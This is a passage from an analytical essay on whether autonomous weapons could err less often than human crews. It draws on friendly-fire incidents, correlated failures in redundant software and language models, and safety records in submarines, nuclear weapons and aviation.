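The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had probably led crew members to distort what they saw without realising it. Once one of them had said "F-14", the others interpreted later information as signs of an attack. The system's design made this easier. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. Aegis also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter. Some later analysts think the captain asked about the old number, which by then belonged to another aircraft that really was descending.

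*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) includes the shootdown among the air-defence failures it uses to argue that automation leaves operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". That describes the Vincennes crew well, but the shootdown is also strong evidence for the first premise, because Aegis had the correct altitude and code and the crew got both wrong. This doesn't show that Aegis would have held fire if left alone, since a correct altitude doesn't establish whether an aircraft is hostile. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and correctly decided that it was not a threat.

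### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at its carrier strike group that night, and the crew on watch thought all friendly aircraft had returned to the carrier. They mistook two F/A-18s coming in to land for anti-ship missiles. U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced the release of the official findings a year later in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

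The cruiser fired at both jets within about a minute. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the first crew ejected moments before the missile exploded, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The investigation, as Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe it, found faults in both the equipment and the crew's work:

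| | Equipment | People and organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying friendly aircraft | The identification system failed repeatedly | Watchstanders did not know that it was not working |
| Sharing positions | The data link was down for about three hours that evening | The crew believed it was working properly |
| Radar | A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar | The cruiser reduced its own coverage to land a helicopter |
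| Planning | | The air-defence plan did not reach every unit, and the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group |
| Stopping | | Nobody acted on calls to cease fire, and the battle watch captain gave no such order for almost five minutes |

The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, but accepted that earlier events, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation. The Navy also found that the identification fault affected other ships, and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

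An automatic ship would have had the same faulty identification system and might have fired just as quickly. But engineers could design it to monitor that system and require stronger evidence before firing whenever the system failed. The crew could not take this precaution because nobody had told them about the failure.

Such errors continue. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a military statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That wording could describe a mistake by the other pilot or a fault in the aircraft's equipment.

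### What the records leave out

None of these records includes the number of decisions people made, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. Suppose soldiers at an army's checkpoints wrongly shoot at 20 cars in a year. If they seriously considered shooting at 2,000 cars, they erred once in 100 decisions, and the earlier drone with three independent channels and a two-of-three vote, at about 3 errors in 10,000, would do far better. If they considered shooting at 200,000 cars, they erred once in 10,000 decisions, and the drone would err about three times as often.

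Most soldiers who decide not to shoot do not file a report about it. The case of the girl with the goats is known because Scharre wrote about it. Some errors also go unrecorded. In another Afghan case, described by CNA, American snipers killed a farmer who was carrying something that looked like a weapon, and learned of their mistake only because Afghan police beside them recognised him. Without the police, he might have been counted as an enemy fighter. The count of known errors is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and correct decisions are almost never counted.

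Figures on civilian deaths can also mix mistakes with crimes. CNA notes that the term "war crime" legally applies only to intentional acts or serious negligence, so an honest misidentification usually does not qualify. Replacing soldiers with machines could prevent killings committed in anger or revenge, but not those that a commander orders.

### People and software on the same task

A direct comparison of people and machines would avoid many of these problems, because testers can count every decision and know every right answer. Civilian researchers have made such comparisons with photographs. In 2015, software misidentified about 4.9 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of images from the web, while one trained person who labelled 1,500 of the pictures misidentified about 5.1 percent. People still did better when researchers blurred or otherwise altered images, but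 in 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models had closed most of that gap.

These results make it plausible that software can match a soldier at identifying a clearly visible vehicle. But the tests used objects that weren't camouflaged to fool the software, and only asked it to identify them. The soldiers in Kunar also had to judge what people were doing and why. A fair test for combat would have to include decoys and civilians who behave oddly.

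CNA urges governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people or objects. It argues that if the autonomous weapon does so less often, using it might count as one of the "feasible precautions" that the laws of war require.

### How far the first premise holds

People regularly make serious errors in combat, even with good equipment and several observers. This makes it plausible that a machine could easily match them at some tasks, but that is unproven for others.

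Machines could most plausibly improve on human decisions where the right answer is already in the data and people misread it under pressure, as on the Vincennes. Software can compare two altitude readings without the bias that comes from expecting an attack. CNA suggests introducing autonomy first in settings such as the air and the sea, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. But Flight 655 shows that the rarity of civilians is not enough protection in airspace that airliners use, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that software can misclassify aircraft too.

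Preventing friendly fire on land is also a promising task for machines. Friendly vehicles can report their positions, and a networked weapon could check all of their positions before it fires. If a unit's position were missing from the network, the weapon would do no better than the pilots at Nasiriyah.

The premise is weakest when the task is to tell civilians from fighters by their behaviour. Soldiers often get this wrong, but in the Afghanistan cases the right judgement depended on what people were carrying, what they wore and what was normal there. A machine could recognise every object in view and still misclassify the people.

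## Whether backup channels fail independently

With a two-of-three vote, the three-channel drone attacked about 3 in 10,000 harmless vehicles, compared with 100 in 10,000 for a drone with one channel. That result assumed that the channels err independently, so that when one mistakes a bus for an army truck, the others are no more likely than usual to do the same. In practice, all three may be viewing the same unusual bus through the same dust, using software trained on the same photographs.

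### What shared failures do to the vote

Engineers often account for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, affects all the channels at once and that the rest affect only that channel.

Suppose each channel still errs for 1 in 100 harmless vehicles, and β is 10 percent. Shared failures then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 10 in 10,000. Voting cannot correct them, because all three channels give the same wrong answer. Each channel also fails separately with a probability of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The chance that two or three separate failures coincide is 3 × 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.991 + 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about 2.4 in 10,000. Altogether, the drone attacks about 12 in 10,000 harmless vehicles, four times as many as before.

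More channels of the same kind can reduce only the 2.4. With a hundred of them, the drone would still attack 10 in 10,000. A stricter voting rule runs into the same limit:

| Share of failures that strike all channels (β) | Harmless vehicles attacked per 10,000 if two of three must agree | If all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 percent | 4 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 12 | 10 |
| 30 percent | 31 | 30 |
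| 100 percent | 100 | 100 |

Shared failures most weaken the strictest rule, under which a drone attacks only if all three channels agree. If only 1 percent of failures are common to all channels, a drone using this rule makes a hundred times as many wrongful attacks as it would if the channels failed independently. If 10 percent are common, it is barely safer than a drone that needs two of the three channels to agree, yet it still fails to attack about 3 in 100 real targets. Anyone who promises an error rate near 1 in a million from three such channels is therefore claiming that no more than about 1 in 10,000 of each channel's failures are shared with the others.

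### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program contain the same faults. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have a separate team write the software for each channel. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

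Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

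Programs from both universities had the same faults, although the students were told not to discuss the project. One condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, two of the points can lie either in the same direction from the third or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the programmers gave similar answers.

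Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for a case was wrong, so these failures were not all wrong launch decisions. The programs were also short, and most of the students had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the common mistakes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises Eckhardt and Lee's theory of why writing programs independently does not guarantee that they fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, the next team's is likely to fail on it too.

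Suppose 2 in 100 harmless vehicles are confusing. Each separately designed channel has an even chance of misjudging a confusing vehicle and judges the other 98 correctly, so it errs on 1 in 100 vehicles, as before. A two-of-three vote also misjudges half of the confusing vehicles, so the two extra channels don't reduce the error rate. If each channel misjudged confusing vehicles four times in five, the vote would do slightly worse than a single channel.

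In general, the chance that two such channels both err on the same input is the square of their average error rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. This equals the chance for independent channels only if every vehicle is equally hard to judge.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. They gave the original specification to coding agents that used 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

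### The loss of Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, to measure its orientation and movement. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a software error that shut down both units.

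The units used software from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number into a format too small to hold large values. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle. With no working unit to switch to, the flight computer treated the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

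The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Neither unit had a hardware fault, and both were programmed to shut down after any software error. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit will probably still work. But a design error affects both units, so the rule switched off, in the board's words, "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. This rule suits a rocket, which cannot pause in flight, better than a drone that can safely hold fire.

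### Correlated errors in learned models

Channels that rely on machine learning can share weaknesses even if different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to make the same errors as other accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

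Improving each channel could therefore make a vote less accurate. In an invented example, engineers halve each channel's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but β rises from 10 to 30 percent because the better channels are more alike. The two-of-three vote then errs about 15 times in 10,000, up from 12. Kim and colleagues did not measure β, but the example shows why a channel's own accuracy is not enough to predict what it adds.

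Researchers usually report a correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects it to the chance that both are wrong:

chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two channels' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each channel errs once in 100 decisions and ρ is 0.1, both err together about 11 times in 10,000. The beta-factor model gives almost the same figure when β is 10 percent, so for rare errors the correlation can serve as a rough estimate of β.

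Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge whether claims were true. The average correlation between models was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet pairs from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With a different method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Lower correlation made little difference partly because the models erred so often that many of their errors would have coincided anyway. Lower correlation should help more when the channels are accurate. If each channel erred in 1 case in 100, the same fall in correlation would reduce joint errors from about 37 to 27 in 10,000. That is a useful reduction, but independent channels would both err in only 1 case in 10,000.

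Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors on 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine models equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Kohli's comparable figures for human annotators were four to six independent votes, so people shared errors less often than the models did.

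A weapon can require all its channels to agree, rather than just a majority. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, but they were unanimous on only 32 percent of the items. A drone that held fire whenever its channels disagreed would also be more accurate, but it would let many real targets go.

Average correlations can also understate how often all channels fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on difficult mathematics problems and found that every model failed on the same 5.2 percent of them. Calculations from the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, but any vote that chooses among the models' answers must fail on those problems, however it weights the answers.

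These experiments used language models, which are a different kind of program from an army-truck detector. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) came closer to the weapon's task by testing software that finds vehicles and other objects in a driving simulator. One detector with one camera handled about 81 percent of objects correctly. With five detectors of different designs, at least one was right about 96 percent of the time. One detector with five cameras reached only 90 percent.

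The choice of designs affected how many objects a pair of detectors covered. Pairs from the popular YOLO family covered about 85 percent, while the most complementary pair covered 93 percent. But majority voting does not always pick the correct detection. The best vote among the five designs scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure, only slightly above the best single detector at 0.588. The five cameras together did worse than the centre camera alone, because the side cameras had a poorer view of the objects being scored.

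None of these results measures what happens when an enemy tries to cause errors. Researchers have often found that an image altered to fool one neural network also fools others, even ones trained separately. An enemy could use this to make several channels err at once, so a β estimated from ordinary traffic may be far too low in war.

### Different sensors, methods and rules

Separate models add little protection if they all depend on the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI systems that share databases and tools, and it also applies to a drone whose three recognition programs use one camera. If glare hides the side of a bus, that side will be missing from the image all three programs use.

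A second kind of sensor removes some of these shared causes. Fog that blinds a camera has much less effect on radar. A painted shape that looks like a truck on camera will not have a truck's heat, so a decoy has to be hot as well as truck-shaped to fool both a camera and a heat sensor. Training each channel on different images helps when one set has gaps. One developer's collection might include local buses that another's lacks, though both could lack a bus model introduced after the war began.

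A backup channel can also use a different method from the main one. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes combining neural networks with simpler systems, such as decision trees and fixed rules, and comparing their outputs before the system acts. In a weapon, a rule-based limiter could block any attack on an object that is too long, too fast or too close to a known hospital. The limiter would only need to detect something inconsistent with an army truck, without being able to recognise one.

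Suppose such a limiter blocks four in five of the wrongful attacks that the three channels approve when β is 10 percent. The error rate falls from about 12 to 2.5 in 10,000, slightly below the rate for three independent channels. A fourth copy of the recognition software could not achieve this reduction. But the limiter would have to catch the errors that all the channels share, and it may depend on the same sensors. A length limit does not protect a minibus as long as an army truck, and even a perfect rule fails if the camera gives the wrong length.

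Engineers have used disagreement between different programs as a safeguard for decades. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals and turned them red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling parts of its wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on. A drone hunting trucks has one, because it can hold fire. A person can also serve as another channel if they have information that the machine lacks.

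### How redundancy can backfire

Adding backups can also create new dangers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described three in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks.

The first reason backup channels may not fail independently is added complexity. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Sagan warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact", because extra parts can interact in ways that nobody planned. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* retells two of his examples. Extra engines can keep an aircraft flying if one stops, but each could also explode and bring the aircraft down. An extra guard could also be working for the attackers.

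Adding redundant channels to a weapon also adds a part that counts their votes, and a fault in that part can defeat three working channels. Safeguards can also interact with other settings, as the standby setting and the automatic mode did in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

Sagan's second danger is shirking, when people take less care because they expect others to catch mistakes. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20 of every 100 wrong targets. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would miss fewer than one. If each relaxes and misses 60, the three together miss about 22, slightly more than the one careful reviewer. In the economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, adding members can likewise make a team less reliable when each member reduces their effort. Shirking can also affect software, because the developers of one channel may test it less thoroughly if they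 know that two other channels will check it.

The third danger is overcompensation, when people use a system more riskily because they think it is safe. For example, an army with single-channel drones might watch one road with 100 army trucks and 9,900 civilian vehicles, and accept 99 wrongful attacks. It then installs three channels and watches 30 such roads, expecting about 89 wrongful attacks because it believes the channels are independent. If β is really 10 percent, the drones make almost 370. The new drones are eight times as accurate as the old ones, but the army attacks nearly four times as many civilian vehicles because it was overconfident.

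UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, applied these concerns to autonomous weapons in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper warns that extra automation can make a weapon harder for its operators to understand, and that a human backup may not work if that person cannot see what the machine is doing. It draws on accidents with other technologies, so it gives reasons to expect such failures in weapons but does not estimate how often they would happen.

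Sagan's three dangers are not equally well supported. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force as it added guards, and the results supported two of the three. None of the dangers shows that redundancy usually does more harm than good. They count most against adding backups without checking how people and equipment respond.

Some safety engineers prefer other protections for that reason. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* ranks redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches, and recommends removing hazards, simplifying systems and installing interlocks, which physically or electronically prevent a dangerous action. For a drone, that could mean a smaller warhead or a fuse that stays locked outside the permitted area.

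### How much an imperfect backup still helps

Engineers who favour redundancy can still defend voting when channels fail together, because a vote can reduce errors even if failures are not independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how much voting would have helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed on 698 of a million cases and a two-of-three vote failed on 37, a reduction by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been roughly 600.

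Littlewood and colleagues also used results from a second experiment, which Eckhardt and others reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). It tested 20 programs under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The benefit of voting varied widely:

| | Failures per million, one channel | Two-of-three vote | Improvement |
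|---|---|---|---|
| Invented drone, independent channels | 10,000 | 298 | 34 times |
| Invented drone, β of 10 percent | 10,000 | about 1,240 | 8 times |
| Knight and Leveson's programs | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Second experiment, least benefit | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| Second experiment, most benefit | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| Ron and colleagues' AI-written programs | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

In the AI-written programs, voting helped most by lowering the worst failure rates. The least reliable program failed 10,469 times in a million, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A vote can overrule one very bad program if the other two are sound, but not if two of the three contain the same mistake.

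Redundancy reduced errors on average in all the real experiments, so the premise that it helps still holds. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Voting generally helped more when Littlewood and colleagues kept only the better programs in Knight and Leveson's data, but in the second experiment it tended to help less when the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it was very difficult, if possible at all, to predict which pattern a new system would follow.

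An army therefore has to measure its channels together, and should compare the result with the best single channel it could buy for the same money. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5 percent. Similarly, three mediocre truck detectors could be a worse purchase than one good detector and a simple limiter.

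The way engineers report the benefit of redundancy can make a shared weakness look minor. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the reliability gained from a vote as a share of the gain expected if the channels failed independently. The drone with a β of 10 percent achieves about 90 percent of the expected gain, but it attacks four times as many harmless vehicles as predicted under independence.

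Voting also changes the mix of errors. In this example, only a tenth of each channel's errors are common to all three channels, but those shared errors make up about four-fifths of the drone's errors after the vote. Other drones with the same channels would share them too, so redundancy inside each drone can greatly lower a fleet's average error rate and still do almost nothing to prevent the mass failure that worries Scharre.

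## What high-reliability engineering has achieved, and under what conditions

Although backups often fail together, some organisations have run very dangerous equipment safely for decades. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and the U.S. Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the safety programme it began in 1963. These records are the best evidence that engineers could make an autonomous weapon safe enough. But they apply to war only if armies can reproduce the conditions that made them possible, and two schools of research disagree about what those conditions were.

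### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads from part to part before anyone can intervene.

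Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into a separate system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light did not show the fault. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

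Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow concluded that when systems like this could cause a catastrophe, people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them." He also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot, who understand the equipment best.

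In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have both of Perrow's properties but few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations, and attributed their safety records to constant training, close attention to small errors and shifting authority to whoever knows most. On a carrier, officers direct routine operations, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. Carriers therefore seemed to have avoided Perrow's dilemma.

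Applied to weapons, Perrow's theory predicts that a fast, complex weapon will eventually fail badly, whichever army uses it. The high-reliability school predicts that a well-trained and self-critical army can avoid such a failure for a very long time.

Nearly any safety record fits both Perrow's prediction and the high-reliability school's. A system with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one, so a long safe period does not refute Perrow. After a disaster, defenders of the high-reliability school can say the organisation had let its standards slip. Near misses are ambiguous too, since in each one something went wrong and something else stopped it. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not show how many others had followed the same practices and failed.

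The practical advice differs more clearly. Someone who accepts Perrow's theory will want weapons that are simpler, allow more time between steps and can do less damage. Scharre takes this view, and values human approval of each attack partly because it slows the system down. Someone persuaded by the high-reliability school will put more effort into training and inspection.

### Submarines that stay watertight

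On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. The boat had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. A shipyard had checked 145 of them, on condition that the checks did not delay the boat, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. At least one joint probably burst, and the spray shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the boat up.

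Within two months the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooding boat resurface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE certifies the design, materials, construction and testing of the parts it covers. Workers must sign a record of each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the boat. The Navy can use them to trace a piece of metal back to the quarry, according to *USS Thresher* (2023), an article from NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships. If the record is missing, the Navy does not certify the work, however well it was done. A repair crew that opens a certified system must document everything it does before the system counts as certified again.

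Separate offices set the technical standards, manage construction and audit the results. A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot waive a standard to save time.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 boats in the 60 years after 1963. Some of the improvement must have other causes, since Thresher was the first nuclear submarine lost and the earlier losses were all older types of boat. But SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of it, because the program addressed specific defects in joints and procedures that the Thresher inquiry had found.

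The programme also nearly decayed. In the mid-1980s, after a series of faults in certified parts, reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and some staff had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. This supports Perrow's pessimism about organisations, although the Navy's own auditors and reviewers caught the problem before a boat was lost.

### Nuclear weapons that do not go off by accident

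Early American nuclear bombs were safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the material inside, so preventing an accidental explosion depended on switches. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts in the review *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion, and the Air Force had flown other bombs with that switch accidentally in the armed position.

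In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation:

- in normal storage and operation, no more than 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime
- in an accident such as a crash or fire, no more than 1 in a million per accident

Sandia's engineers soon concluded they could not check these numbers against experience, because there had been too few accidents and the next one might be quite different. They burned and crushed components to see how the parts failed, and showed officials the results in a "burned board room". Melted circuit boards had formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch.

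The engineers then designed weapons around predictable physical behaviour. Barriers isolate the detonators and other critical parts from stray electricity. A switch called a strong link is the only way through a barrier, and it opens only for a complex pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Since a hot enough fire could destroy the barrier and the strong link, designers also include a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to detonate. The weak link melts at a temperature the barriers can survive, so the weapon becomes a dud before its protection fails.

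Designers reach the required probabilities by combining independent sets of protections, whose chances of failure multiply. If each set fails once in 1,000 accidents, two sets fail together once in a million and three once in a billion. As with the drone's channels, this works only without common-cause failures. If two sets shared 1 percent of their failures, they would fail together about 11 times in a million, far above Walske's limit. Weaver accepts that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. But engineers can test the temperature at which a weak link melts much more easily than they can predict which photographs will confuse a neural network.

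The record of no accidental detonations is less direct evidence for this design than it seems. By 1990 only half the American stockpile had it, and the last accident Weaver lists happened in 1980. Separable nuclear material, older switches and luck therefore account for much of the record. The design spread slowly because commanders worried that each extra switch might stop a weapon from working in war, and because replacing or altering old weapons was expensive.

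Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected it to be a hard case for Perrow, since there had been no accidental detonation or war. But he found many near-accidents, including some that safety measures had helped to create. In January 1968, a B-52 with four nuclear weapons crashed about seven miles from the runway at Thule air base in Greenland. The bomber had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if headquarters suddenly lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken link. If the bomber had crashed onto the base, headquarters could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it would in an attack.

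Sagan also found that military organisations played down their failures, which made it harder to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. His evidence is strong against the claim that discipline alone kept nuclear weapons safe, but weaker against the engineers' approach, because Sandia learned from the accidents, even if the armed forces were slow to adopt the lessons.

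An autonomous weapon could use a strong link switch to prevent firing in storage or transit. But Walske's limits apply only until a weapon receives its first arming signal. The wrongful attacks in dispute happen after a commander has deliberately activated the weapon, when the switch no longer prevents firing.

### Airliners and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation engineers aim for similar numbers while the equipment is running. The best-known target allows each failure that could destroy a large aircraft to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted system failures to cause fewer than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours, and they divided that limit among the different failures that could destroy the aircraft, which they assumed numbered about 100.

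Designers of flight controls try to meet this target with duplicate equipment and strict rules about independence. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *AC 25.1309-1B*, failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The three-channel drone calculation assumed this independence without showing it.

The airliner target does not cover every cause of a crash. The FAA guidance classes a design mistake as an "error", not a "failure", and relies on disciplined development to find and correct them. It also leaves sabotage out of the external events that engineers must consider. Misidentifying a bus is closer to a design error than to a broken part, and an enemy's decoy is closer to sabotage than to bad weather. A weapon's hardware could therefore meet the airliner target and the weapon could still often attack the wrong vehicles.

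The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with a dangerous weakness. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down in certain conditions, because the aircraft tended to pitch up. MCAS was meant as a safeguard, but it acted on data from a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* identified this as a vulnerability. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*, false data from one sensor made MCAS force two airliners into repeated dives. Both planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

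Boeing had counted on pilots to correct any malfunction, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Courthouse News reports that Boeing's test data showed them taking more than ten. According to AirInsight, the House investigators also found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before the aircraft could return to service.

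The rules against single failures were sound, but Boeing underestimated how serious this failure could be. An army would make the same mistake if it approved a weapon that relied on one sensor because it assumed an operator would stop the weapon within seconds.

Even automation that improves safety can weaken the human backup. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and everyone aboard died. The CSET study of automation bias notes that automation has made flying safer but has also given pilots less practice at taking over in difficult conditions.

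### Aegis and aircraft carriers in combat

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, is closer to an autonomous weapon than any of these examples. According to CSET, its crews decide in advance how much it may do by switching on separate sets of rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. One set sends identification requests to every aircraft in a chosen area. Another labels aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile based on their position, speed, course and replies. A third selects threats and prompts the crew to fire. Only a mode called Auto-Special fires without the crew's approval. It fires at objects that meet preset conditions, and the crew can halt it.

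Scharre describes in *Army of None* how crews write these rules, test them and practise with them before they need them. Crews can then compare a rule with known airline routes when they are not under fire. The Navy also assigns several qualified sailors to identify aircraft, even when the system could do so alone.

These precautions do not always lead crews to hold fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the identification equipment might malfunction, but still told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. That rule protects the ship but endangers friendly or civilian aircraft with broken transponders.

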